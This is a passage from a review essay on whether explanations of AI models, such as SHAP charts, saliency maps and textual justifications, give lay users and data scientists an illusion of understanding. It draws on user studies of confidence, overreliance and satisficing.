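*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) added the missing test. Its 189 participants had to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Those who claim later receive higher monthly payments, but for fewer years. In a practice round of ten cases, everyone saw the correct ages after answering. A third saw nothing else, a third also read an empty explanation from an AI agent, and a third also read an informative one, which the researchers called actionable. For one person who should claim at 70, the empty version stated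 only that 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. The informative version explained that the person would live a long time and should wait for higher payments.

Participants then solved ten new cases without help. Their average error was 2.52 years after informative explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. Error was significantly lower after informative explanations than after empty ones. Compared with no explanation, informative explanations led to significantly higher bonuses for accuracy, but the difference in error was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The abstract's statement that people with informative explanations outperformed both other groups is therefore slightly overstated.

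People were equally satisfied with the agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, whether its explanations were empty or informative. But two of the three statements used to measure satisfaction were about enjoyment, and a person can enjoy using an agent without believing that it taught them anything. Participants also rated three statements about whether the explanations had helped. These ratings were slightly higher for the informative explanations, but the result was too uncertain to establish either a difference or equality. Participants who felt that the explanations had helped tended to make smaller errors (r = −0.32), while satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to error (r = −0.07). If a study can include only one kind of rating, asking people whether they learned something seems better than asking whether they were satisfied.

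This is fairly good evidence that satisfaction can be independent of what an explanation teaches, but the explanations were sentences about pensions, and the test measured whether people had learned the rules for choosing an age, which is not quite the same as understanding an AI model. People may be harder to fool with pictures. Shymanski and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who saw meaningful heat maps differed significantly in confidence from those who saw meaningless ones.

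Empty explanations can also affect ratings and behaviour in opposite ways. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) had 80 people guess whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last, then showed them predictions from a pretend AI that was right half the time. Half of the participants also read a fluent justification that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Fewer of them followed the AI's suggestions and they were more critical of its performance, yet they reported trusting it more. Only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire, so the higher trust may not be a real effect. If it is, a researcher using only the questionnaire would have been wrong about what people did.

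### Confidence and accuracy in the same unit

A more direct approach is to ask people, after each test question, how likely they think it is that their answer is correct. The researcher can then calculate:

overconfidence = mean confidence − share of correct answers

Suppose novices in machine learning and AI experts answer questions about the loan model, some with a chart and others with a text. These figures are invented:

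| | Novices, chart | Novices, text | Experts, chart | Experts, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 75% | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| Correct answers | 45% | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Overconfidence | 30 points | 5 points | 10 points | 5 points |

With the chart, the experts are more confident than the novices but less overconfident, because they get more answers right. Both groups are overconfident by 5 points with text, so the chart adds 25 points for novices and 5 for experts. Without the text columns for comparison, the novices' 30 points with the chart might just mean that they overrate themselves whatever they read. Results like these would strongly support the claim that visual explanations create an illusion of understanding and that novices are more prone to it.

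Everyone has to answer the same questions, because people often fail to notice how hard a question is. If harder questions reduced accuracy by 20 points but confidence by only 5, overconfidence would rise by 15 points without any change in the explanation. Average overconfidence also doesn't measure whether people can tell which of their answers are wrong. Someone who is 60% confident in every answer and gets 60% right has an average overconfidence of zero, but can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones. A loan officer needs to be able to do this to decide when to ask a colleague for help.

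Researchers can also misjudge overconfidence if they sort people into novices and experts by their scores on the same test they use to measure it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that regression to the mean explains some of non-experts' apparent tendency to overestimate their abilities, although how much is debated. Suppose everyone in a study knows enough to get half the questions right on average and reports 50% confidence. On a test of eight questions, some will be unlucky and get two right, and others will be lucky and get six. The unlucky ones will look overconfident by 25 points and the lucky ones underconfident by 25, even though they all judged their knowledge correctly. Researchers can avoid this by sorting people by their training or by a separate test.

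Chromik and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in each prediction on a five-point scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident", so overconfidence cannot be calculated by subtracting the share of correct answers from confidence. The two groups can still be compared. The crowd workers were more confident than the moderated participants but less accurate, with answers off by an average of 1.22 bands rather than 1.07, so at least one group's confidence must have been misplaced. The crowd workers had also spent less than half as long exploring the table. But the groups differed in recruitment and supervision too, and both consisted mostly of people without practical knowledge of AI, so the comparison does not show how novices and experts differ.

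### When people have to decide for themselves

Even a well-measured illusion about a model may have little effect on someone's decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether people's ratings, or their success in predicting an AI's output, reliably showed how well they would make the decision themselves.

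Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food. A pretend AI classed each plate by whether fat made up at least a given percentage of its nutrients, and was right three times out of four. For half of the plates, the explanation was visual: photographs of four other plates that the AI had classed as similar. For the rest, it was textual: a list of the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. The two kinds of explanation differed in the information they contained as well as in format.

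In one experiment, 183 people did a proxy task, which was to predict the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time whether the AI's explanation showed photographs or listed ingredients, but 62% of them preferred the AI that showed photographs. In the other experiment, 65 people saw the AI's recommendation and explanation and judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more.

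People did about equally well with both explanations when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with photographs and only 48% of the time with lists. They were better at catching mistakes with the explanation they liked and trusted less. A developer who relied on ratings from people making real decisions would have chosen the lists, which led to more overreliance, while one who relied on accuracy in the proxy task would have seen no difference.

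People here preferred words but caught more of the AI's mistakes with pictures, which is the opposite of the mismatch in Szymanski and colleagues' 2021 experiment. They did not report understanding the AI better with either explanation, so this is another case of a preference without a stronger feeling of understanding. The difference in catching mistakes rests on only three wrong recommendations per person for each kind of explanation, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

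The feeling of understanding did have some basis. People who saw explanations rated their understanding slightly higher than the 19 people who saw the AI's recommendations without explanations (3.84 versus 3.67 out of 5), and they also made more correct decisions (74% versus 68%). But someone who always copied the AI would have been right 75% of the time.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the two tasks gave different results because people have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer, but can ignore it when making a decision. A follow-up with eleven people supports this. They made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the photographs, as most people had in the proxy task. Having to talk about the explanations probably made them pay more attention.

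Rozenblit and Keil's procedure may have a similar effect when researchers use it to test explanations of AI. Chromik and colleagues gave people up to ten minutes to work out how the model behaved and then had them write 50 to 100 words about it. Few lenders would study a model this way before approving a loan. People who only glance at the shading may understand less than these participants did, and they normally won't see a test result that might make them reconsider.

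## Why can a picture feel more informative than it is?

Chromik and colleagues summarise the four causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed for the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. They mistake knowing the names of a thing's parts for knowing how the parts work together. They have no clear idea what a complete explanation of a mechanism would include, whereas they can easily tell when they have answered a simple factual question, such as the name of a capital city. And most people rarely explain anything complicated, so they seldom discover that they can't.

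The first cause is clearly connected to pictures, because Rozenblit and Keil found that the illusion was most robust for things whose workings people can see. Someone looking at a bicycle can work out how the pedals turn the back wheel, and may later believe they knew it already. A chart might have a similar effect. While it is on the screen, users can look up how much income mattered to a prediction, and they can easily mistake being able to look it up for knowing it.

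### Remembered examples and named parts

Chromik and colleagues expected the first two causes to matter most for SHAP explanations. They argued that people who study explanations of single predictions remember a simplified version of a few of them and mistake it for knowledge of the whole model. Suppose a loan officer has seen missed payments only among applicants who had also just started a new job. Each time, the bar for the missed payment was 25 points long. The officer remembers that a missed payment adds 25 points and expects the same for an applicant who has had one job for years, but that applicant's bar would be only 10 points long.

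Six of Chromik and colleagues' participants thought aloud while exploring the shaded table of loan requests. One soon decided that credit history matched the prediction, then loaded more applicants and found an exception. Others settled on partial rules, such as that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed that another feature, such as gender, also affected the prediction. When participants later wrote down how the model worked, some relied on these partial rules and on the colours they remembered.

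People build general rules from a few cases, but it is less clear whether the rules made participants feel that they understood the model. Some participants said they found it hard to judge when to generalise from an unusual case, so they had at least some doubts about their rules.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that when people are asked how a device works, they substitute the easier question of what it does. Something similar may explain why Chromik and colleagues' crowd workers rated their understanding above the middle of the scale before they had seen any explanation. They knew the model's inputs and purpose, but that justified only the lowest rating.

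All six people who thought aloud realised that the features interacted, although they often misjudged how much. These six were supervised, and Chromik and colleagues believe that the unsupervised crowd workers noticed fewer of the interactions.

Lack of practice looks like the weakest of the four causes here. About three-quarters of the participants in both groups said they often explained complex things to other people, yet most participants still lowered their ratings by the end. However, explaining a seminar to a fellow student does little to prepare someone to explain 100 decision trees.

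### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

A person can also remember an explanation perfectly and still infer too much from it. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested for this mistake separately from ordinary misunderstanding. They recruited 200 crowd workers in Britain, 79% of whom reported no or negligible knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw explanations of models that used measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI) to predict whether a patient had a high risk of a chronic disease.

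The model was a decision tree for about half of the participants and a logistic regression for the others. A logistic regression multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The researchers chose these simple models so that every explanation would be accurate, and no misunderstanding could be caused by a faulty approximation of the model.

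Each participant saw four explanations in random order. One was a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall. Another was a decision surface, a plot of how one patient's prediction would change if two measurements varied and the rest stayed fixed. A third was a counterfactual explanation, a sentence giving the smallest change that would have led to a better result for the patient. The fourth was the model itself, drawn as a tree or written as an equation with a table of weights. Each explanation covered a different disease and patient so that participants could not combine what they learned.

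For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The first was about information in the explanation, such as which measurement had the longest bar. The second was about related information that the explanation left out, so the right answer was always "cannot infer".

| Explanation | Format | Correct about what it contained | Correct about what it left out |
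|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | Plot | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | Bar chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | Sentence | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | Tree, or equation and table | 50% | about 27% |

Xuan and colleagues report the 39% directly, and the three approximate figures follow from their regression coefficients. Someone guessing at random would get a third of the statements in the last column right, so participants did worse than chance for three of the four explanations.

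This was partly because they seldom answered "cannot infer", choosing it for an average of 1.875 of the eight statements. Combined with the table, this average implies that they chose it about 28% of the time when it was right and about 19% of the time when it was wrong, so they had some sense of what an explanation could not tell them, but not much.

### Why people fill the gaps

Two of the statements suggest different reasons for the mistakes. For one, about the bar chart, participants had to judge whether increasing a person's BMI and insulin would increase their predicted risk. The bars showed only how important each measurement was, not whether a higher value raised or lowered the risk. But most people have heard that a high BMI is bad for health, and participants may have relied on that knowledge to answer. Collaris and colleagues' participants probably did the same when they assumed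 that a higher crime rate would lower a predicted house price. They did not get this idea from the chart, but nothing in the chart kept them from attributing it to the model.

Participants who saw the decision surface had to judge whether the two measurements in the plot were the most influential of all seven. Xuan and colleagues had picked the two at random from those with any importance. It is understandable to assume that the plot shows the most important measurements, because people usually explain things to each other that way. Liao and Varshney draw on a review by Miller, who found that people rarely give the complete cause of an event and instead select a few causes. A mechanic who mentions the brakes and the tyres presumably thinks they matter more than the radio. Users may expect software to select in the same way, even when a designer has picked two features for convenience and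 not told them.

### Are easy explanations more misleading?

Xuan and colleagues conclude that highly comprehensible explanations are more likely to mislead, but their table of results supports this less well than their title suggests. Participants understood what the decision surface showed far better than what the model itself showed (85% versus 50%), but were almost equally bad at recognising what each left out. In the regression, only the counterfactual sentence differed significantly from the model itself on this second measure; the decision surface and the bar chart did not. If easier explanations were generally more misleading, the model itself should have misled participants least, because they understood it least.

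The comparison between participants doesn't support the claim either. Those who understood more of what the explanations contained were not significantly worse at recognising what the explanations left out. They also weren't significantly better, which is more worrying because a designer might hope that a reader who understands a chart will also know its limits.

The sentence misled people least, but this may not be because it was a sentence. It also contained different information from the bar chart and the plot, and Xuan and colleagues had to write a different test statement for each explanation. They deliberately presented each explanation in its most common format and did not set out to compare formats. A fair comparison would present the same counterfactual both as a sentence and as a picture.

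Trouble reading charts does not explain the results well. Xuan and colleagues tested everyone's graph literacy. People with higher scores understood slightly less of what the explanations contained (r = −0.20), and their scores were not significantly related to recognising what was missing. The test was crude, with only four questions, and the negative correlation is odd enough that it may be a fluke, but the results don't show that better chart readers avoid inferring too much.

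### Confidence in the wrong answers

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Their confidence averaged 72 on statements about what the explanations contained, and they were right 64% of the time. Their confidence averaged 67 on statements about what the explanations left out, but they were right about 28% of the time. If we treat the ratings as percentages, participants were overconfident by about 8 points on the first kind of statement and about 39 points on the second.

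Some of this gap is the usual failure to notice that a question is hard. But for statements about what the bar chart and the model itself left out, participants who answered wrongly were significantly more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer". The difference was not significant for the other two explanations.

The researchers found that the least confident quarter of participants chose "cannot infer" 1.95 times on average, barely more than the overall average of 1.875. Some people may have chosen it simply because they didn't know, which would make the correct answers look less confident, but this can't account for much.

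Participants' ratings of the explanations fit one of Rozenblit and Keil's remaining causes, the lack of a clear idea of what a complete explanation would include. Participants found the bar chart and the decision surface easier to understand than the other two explanations, and were more inclined to agree that they were "sufficiently detailed". Yet the model itself contained everything about how it made predictions, while the decision surface covered two measurements for one patient. People seem to have judged whether an explanation was detailed enough by how much they had taken in, which can't reveal what the explanation left out.

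### Do pictures persuade by themselves?

All of these causes could apply to sentences as well as charts. A stronger claim is that pictures are persuasive whatever they contain. The best-known evidence for this comes from psychology and concerns brain images, which look much like saliency maps, with a few coloured patches on a grey image.

McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, gave 156 students three short articles about invented brain research. One made the flawed argument that watching television improves mathematical ability because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Each student read one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture. The pictures only repeated information from the text. Students agreed most strongly that the scientific reasoning made sense when the article had a brain image. The bar graph made an article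 seem better written but not better reasoned.

A second experiment, with 128 students, compared the brain image with a colourful map of brain activity that was less recognisable as a brain. The students rated the reasoning higher with the brain image, which McCabe and Castel took as evidence that visual complexity alone did not explain the effect. But the difference was small, and if the type of image had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would still occur about 7% of the time.

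In the third experiment, 108 students read a real news article about using brain scans to detect lies. Those who saw a brain image beside the article rated their agreement with its conclusion 0.26 points higher on a four-point scale, the largest of the three effects.

Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the third experiment ten times with a total of 1,971 people. When they combined their results with the original ones, they found that the brain image raised agreement by only 0.07 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14, so it may have had no effect.

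A picture can help people understand and remember a text when it connects the text with something familiar, as a diagram of a bicycle pump does. People tend to take the resulting feeling of ease as a sign that a statement is true. Michael and colleagues suggest that a brain image means little to people who don't know where the frontal lobes are. To most readers, it may be no more helpful than an ink blot. If that is right, a saliency map should be more persuasive when it highlights something the viewer recognises, such as a dog's ears, than when it highlights an unfamiliar patch of lung.

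The replications are good evidence that adding a scientific-looking picture does not by itself make people believe a claim. But they don't show that people read charts correctly, so pictures could still mislead. They compared a brain image with no image, so they did not retest whether a brain image is more persuasive than a bar graph. The image also added no information, whereas a visual explanation of a model is usually the user's only source for the information it shows.

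People may also like a display for its realism even when the realism makes a task harder. Harvey Smallman and Mark St. John called this "naive realism", and Smallman and Mary Hegarty later tested it with weather maps. Details that the task did not require slowed people down, but they still chose the more detailed maps a fair part of the time. This is closer to illusory satisfaction than the brain-image effect is, because it involves people preferring a display that hinders them. Both the better and worse displays were maps, so the result is not evidence against pictures in general.

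### Words can do the same

Irrelevant text can also make an explanation more satisfying, which is a reason to doubt that pictures have a special power to create false understanding. In a 2008 experiment by Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, people rated good and bad explanations of psychological findings, half of which included irrelevant neuroscience. The added neuroscience made explanations, especially bad ones, more satisfying to people with no training and to students on a neuroscience course, but not to neuroscience experts.

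Michael and colleagues repeated the part of the original experiment about bad explanations five times. Across the original and the replications, irrelevant neuroscience raised satisfaction by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57). That is 6.7% of the scale, compared with 2.4% for the brain image. The two experiments used different materials and questions, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but the effect of words replicated much better than the effect of the picture. Michael and colleagues point out that the news article in the brain-image experiment already contained neuroscience language, so adding the picture might have made little difference.

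*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, by Cruz and Lombrozo, is the fullest study of why this happens, with nine experiments and 6,698 participants. They began with circular explanations, which only restate what they are supposed to explain. One was that crushing candy can produce visible light because the candy is crushed. In the version with jargon, "charged leptons collide" and the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves.

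Participants found circular explanations more satisfying when they contained jargon. When jargon replaced ordinary words, they rated these explanations 0.40 points more satisfying, even though they found them 0.48 points less comprehensible. Jargon did not make explanations more satisfying if they already described the steps between cause and effect, and it made those explanations less satisfying when it replaced ordinary words.

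Cruz and Lombrozo think that people can tell when a circular explanation has a gap, but assume that the jargon fills it. In a further experiment, people reported fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon, and this accounted for part of the increase in satisfaction. Jargon also made the source seem more expert, but it did so for complete explanations too, so respect for expertise can't explain why only the circular ones became more satisfying. Invented words such as "dryholysis" also increased satisfaction, so the reason can't be that people learned something from the real terms.

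After people tried to explain the phenomenon themselves, their satisfaction with the jargon fell by 0.42 points, while their satisfaction with plain circular explanations rose slightly. Something similar happened to Chromik and colleagues' moderated participants when they had to write down how the loan model worked.

The same account could apply to a chart. A user who sees a long red bar beside "credit history" knows that something connects credit history with the predicted risk, and may assume that the bar represents the connection. Log-odds on the axis might make the chart more satisfying, because its maker would seem to understand the details. The participants in these experiments didn't see charts, though, so it would be worth testing whether an invented unit on the axis makes a SHAP plot more satisfying.

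These results also suggest that ease isn't the only reason people overestimate their understanding. Participants in Xuan and colleagues' study preferred explanations that were easier to follow. But jargon made explanations both harder to follow and more satisfying. People may overrate a clear chart because it is easy to follow, and an obscure one because they trust that somebody else has filled the gaps. A designer who fixes one of these problems could make the other worse.

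### Fast and slow judgement

Liao and Varshney explain many of these mistakes with dual-process theories, which distinguish fast, intuitive thinking that relies on mental shortcuts from slow, effortful analytical thinking. They argue that users often think intuitively and may treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the model is competent. They mention one study in which people associated numbers with intelligence. Designers of explanations, however, tend to assume that users will think analytically about every detail.

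The theory predicts that people will rely more on shortcuts when they lack the ability or motivation to analyse an explanation. Liao and Varshney connect this prediction to the 2021 experiment by Szymanski and colleagues, reasoning that novices are less able to analyse an explanation and so should be more prone to illusory satisfaction. People under time pressure should also be more prone to it, regardless of their expertise.

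Chromik and colleagues designed one study with a moderator, whom they expected to encourage careful thought, and another with crowd workers, whom they expected to take shortcuts. The crowd workers were indeed quicker, more confident and less accurate. But both groups rated their understanding about equally after exploring the table, and their ratings fell by similar amounts by the end. This suggests that fast thinking was not the main cause of the illusion, since the moderated participants spent two and a half times as long with the table and should otherwise have been much less affected.

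Xuan and colleagues found that people with more education were slightly better at recognising what an explanation left out, which fits the theory. The time participants spent does not fit it. They spent about three minutes on each of the four explanations, including the ones they found easy, so rushing does not explain their mistakes with the bar chart. But time is an imperfect measure of thought, because a person can spend three minutes confirming a first impression.

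In one of Liao's studies, people helped to train a model by labelling examples, and some of them saw explanations of its predictions. The explanations made people with a low "need for cognition", meaning little inclination to think hard, less satisfied. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such people rely on mental shortcuts, which should have made them easy to please. They may have accurately judged the explanations to be tiresome. A theory that predicts false satisfaction in unmotivated people must also predict when an explanation will mislead them and when it will just annoy them, and Liao and Varshney acknowledge that nobody yet knows which shortcuts explanations trigger.

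Knowledge doesn't necessarily protect people either. An engineer who reads SHAP plots every day is better able to analyse one, but has also learned to read them quickly and may see no reason to slow down. *Understanding, fast and shallow* notes that researchers have found the illusion of explanatory depth in both novice and expert adults. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil argue that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, especially when a precise mathematical model fits their data well. A model can predict well without capturing the causes of what it predicts, and people who know enough to recognise a good fit are often the most impressed by it.

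## Does knowing machine learning protect against the illusion?

When researchers tested people who build models for a living, many could neither explain what a chart showed nor notice when it showed something absurd. Professionals should have been able to do both if illusory satisfaction came mainly from not knowing machine learning, as Liao and Varshney's wording suggests.

### Data scientists and the 38-year-olds

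Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, asked six data scientists at a large technology company what usually goes wrong in their work, then built those problems into a task. The task used 1994 US census data and a model that predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. For a tenth of the people who earned more than that, the researchers replaced the person's age with 38, the average age in the data. Data scientists often fill in missing values with an average, but here doing so made the model's predictions jump at exactly 38.

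Eleven data scientists explored the data and the model with one of two sets of charts. Five had SHAP charts of a collection of decision trees. The other six had charts of a generalised additive model, which makes its prediction by adding up a separate curve for each feature. Charts of such a model show the model itself, not a simpler stand-in. The researchers then asked questions designed to bring out six problems:

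| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Some ages replaced with the average | 4 |
| The same kind of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| The same information about education included twice | 3 |
| Working hours sorted into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Data from 1994 used for predictions today | 10 |
| Too few examples to work out how to improve the model | 8 |

Participants got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, but on average each noticed only about two and a half of the six problems. Even that average overstates how well they read the charts, because most of the successes were on the last two problems. The researchers had asked directly whether a model trained on 1994 data would work now, which people could doubt without seeing a chart. The other four problems were flaws in the data that the charts could have exposed, and the 11 participants noticed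 them only 11 times out of a possible 44.

The participants were still confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the ages, found that it agreed with SHAP, and concluded that all was good, but the two agreed because both used the same altered ages. A lay user without the training to run the test could not have made this mistake.

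Several participants trusted the tools because other people used them. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Two others largely gave up on the charts, one after asking whether they were supposed to measure the force plot with calipers.

### What the axes mean

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with at least some experience of machine learning. About half saw the normal charts. The others saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names, so that the least important features appeared the most important.

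Every chart had an axis for a score, which in SHAP's case is the attribution. Participants explained in their own words what this axis represented:

| Description of the score axis | Chart of one prediction | Chart of one feature's effect | Chart of the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Accurate but incomplete | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
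| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

This test is harsh in one respect, because a data scientist can find the longest bar without being able to define a Shapley value. But participants in the last row often mistook the scores for the model's predictions. In the loan example, someone making this mistake would read a bar of 25 points as a 25% risk of default for an applicant whose predicted risk was 60%.

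Rearranging the names had less effect than one would hope. People who saw the rearranged names were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had taken in some of what the charts showed. But they were about as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable, and rated the model about as ready for real use. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds of participants leaned towards deploying the model, 14.2% were neutral and 18.3% rated it as unready. One participant with rearranged charts put together a story about a married, college-educated white man with a full-time job, and found that it "makes actual sense". The participant seems to have filled the gap with common sense, much as Xuan and colleagues' crowd workers did.

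The charts were only one reason participants were willing to deploy the model. Many relied on their experience with similar models, and one would have deployed it simply because its performance figures looked good.

Within this group, more experience helped. People who had used machine learning for longer answered more of the multiple-choice questions about the charts correctly, were less confident that the model was reasonable (r = −0.27), and were less willing to deploy it. Participants who were more confident that they understood the charts also tended to read them better (r = 0.49). Experience did not always help, though. A participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while one with four years' experience saw no problems in charts with the wrong feature names.

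The survey shows that training doesn't remove illusory satisfaction, but we can't tell from it whether data scientists are less prone to it than lay users, because all 197 respondents had some training.

### Professionals who did better without the charts

Four years later, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added a group without ready-made charts. They recruited 119 machine learning practitioners and gave them the same census data, again with some ages replaced by 38. Four groups had explanation tools: SHAP charts, charts of a generalised additive model, or one of two interactive dashboards. The fifth had an ordinary programming notebook and had to find or write code for any explanation they wanted, with optional hints. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model:

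| Tool | Correct answers | Minutes spent on the questions |
|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 59% | 19.7 |
| Generalised additive model charts | 44% | 3.9 |
| SHAP charts | 42% | 4.6 |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 41% | 3.3 |
| Google's What-If Tool | 42% | 4.6 |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40% on average. The practitioners with explanation tools scored only slightly higher.

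However, they often chose an answer that looked obvious from the chart but was wrong, rather than guessing. One question showed a chart of a single prediction with the outcome removed and asked what the model had predicted. Adding up the bars would have shown that it had predicted a high income, because the positive contributions outweighed the negative ones. The tempting answer was a low income, because the model's starting value had a large negative influence.

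Kaur and colleagues attribute these mistakes to "satisficing", or settling for an answer that seems good enough. People with the charts found such an answer within minutes, while the group without them read documentation and wrote code. The two interactive dashboards were meant to encourage more careful thought, but people found them tiring and did no better with them than with static charts.

The experiment can't separate the effect of a chart from the effect of having to work for one. The group without ready-made explanations could open a hint containing the same chart of a single prediction that the others saw, and could make more charts by programming. The results suggest that professionals think less when a tool gives them a finished chart, which is worrying because the tool is meant to save them the work of making one. The results aren't evidence that charts contain less useful information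 than code.

This also counts against Liao and Varshney's claim that experts gain more from explanations than AI novices do. The practitioners here scored about 15 to 18 percentage points lower with explanations than without. Their experience varied a lot, and some were close to novices, but experience made little difference. People who had spent more hours with explanation tools chose the obvious wrong answer slightly less often. However, experience explained only about 9% of the variation in how often people made this mistake, and it did not make satisficing less likely overall.

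People who were more confident in their answers tended to get fewer of them right (r = −0.25), the opposite of what Kaur and colleagues found in 2020. Part of the reason may be that the correlation pools all five groups. The group without ready-made explanations was the most accurate and the most cautious, which would produce a negative correlation even if confidence was a good guide to accuracy within each group.

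### Beginners and professionals side by side

Two small studies from 2026 compared novices in machine learning with experts. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists used SHAP to explore a model that predicted which *Titanic* passengers survived. The researchers sorted participants into the two groups with a knowledge test and an interview. They had also tried asking people to rate their own knowledge of AI, but dropped that questionnaire because almost everyone gave themselves high ratings. This is another reason to be wary of the self-reported expertise in the experiments by Delarue and colleagues and by Collaris and colleagues.

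On ten questions about the model, the novices averaged 81% and the experts 74%, with nearly equal confidence (5.95 and 6.1 out of 7). In groups this small, a seven-point gap would occur by chance about one time in three, so the novices may not really have been better. But the experts' knowledge gave them no apparent advantage on these questions.

Novices studied the SHAP tutorial and charts closely, went back to them before answering, and treated what they found as the truth about the model. Experts came with their own hypotheses, read one chart of each kind and skimmed the others. They asked how SHAP calculates its values and often preferred to run their own analysis.

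When a chart showed something odd, several experts distrusted SHAP, although the cause was the data or the model. Their scepticism would have helped if the charts had been wrong, but only two of the twelve distinguished problems with SHAP from problems with the data or the model. An expert who blames the chart for a spike at age 38 may discard the one display that could have revealed the altered ages.

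These novices were data scientists, and nearly everyone in the study held a master's degree or a doctorate. They knew far more about models than the lay users in Szymanski and colleagues' 2021 experiment, so their good scores don't contradict that experiment's results.

The second study, *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026), looked at satisfaction. Ten machine learning novices and ten experts tested DashAI, a program for training models without writing code. It offered SHAP charts, partial dependence plots and a chart of permutation feature importance, which measures how much worse a model performs when a feature's values are shuffled among the records. The novices rated these explanations higher than the experts did and mostly agreed that they were useful, accurate and trustworthy. The experts were more likely to complain that details were missing.

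The difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.082), although Abarca and colleagues call it marginally significant. They also reduced each person's average rating to "above the median" or "below the median", which loses information from an already small sample of 20 people.

Even a clear difference in ratings would not have shown that the novices' satisfaction was illusory. If the novices interpreted the charts as well as the experts did, their satisfaction was justified. Participants completed between 80% and 100% of the tasks that involved explanations, but these figures combine both groups, and one task was simply to open the right screen. The experts may have given lower ratings only because they wanted to diagnose faults in the model, which takes more detail.

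### Why both groups were impressed by numbers

Training in AI can also give people new reasons to trust an explanation they don't understand. *The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 53 crowd workers who reported no knowledge of AI or programming. Both groups watched videos of three robots crossing dangerous terrain to fetch food. The robots made identical moves and differed only in how they explained them.

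One robot gave reasons in ordinary sentences. Another only announced its moves, such as "I will move right." The third displayed a row of unlabeled numbers. These were Q-values, which estimate the future reward from each possible move, and the robot always made the move with the highest value. Nobody told the participants this, and the numbers couldn't show why one move had a higher value than another.

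Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including how understandable and how intelligent they seemed. The students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but ranked it as more intelligent. The crowd workers also found it harder to understand, but their intelligence rankings did not differ significantly among the three robots. Across all five qualities, the odds of ranking the robot with the numbers higher were about twice as high for students as for crowd workers.

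The groups gave different reasons in their written answers. Many students took the numbers as evidence of an algorithm. Even when they admitted that they didn't know what the numbers meant, they expected to understand them soon and use them to find faults in the robot. A few worked out that the robot chose the move with the highest number. Some crowd workers reasoned in nearly the opposite way. One judged the robot to be intelligent because its output was incomprehensible. The crowd workers trusted that somebody understood the numbers, much as Cruz and Lombrozo's participants assumed that jargon filled the gap in a circular explanation.

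Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had "unwarranted faith in numbers", the students more so. This seems too strong, because both groups ranked the robot with the numbers last or joint last on every quality except intelligence. The students also had some reason to value the numbers, since an engineer who knows that they are Q-values can use them to see which moves the robot nearly made. The experiment didn't test whether anyone could predict the robot's next move, so it can't show how much people overestimated their understanding. The students had recently taken exams on the technique the robots used, which may have made them unusually hopeful about the numbers.

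None of the robots used a chart, but SHAP charts are full of numbers. Someone with a technical background may look at a waterfall plot, feel that they could work out the details if they had to, and never do it.

### Saliency maps of models that had learned nothing

Machine learning experts also decide which explanation methods to develop and recommend, often by eye. A saliency map that highlights a bird but not the branch looks like good evidence that the model recognised the bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) observed that visual appeal had often guided the development of such methods, and tested whether the maps depended on the model at all.

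Everything a neural network learns in training is stored in its weights, the numbers it uses to combine its inputs. The researchers replaced these weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back until nothing the network had learned was left. They redrew the saliency maps after each step. A map that shows what the network has learned should change drastically.

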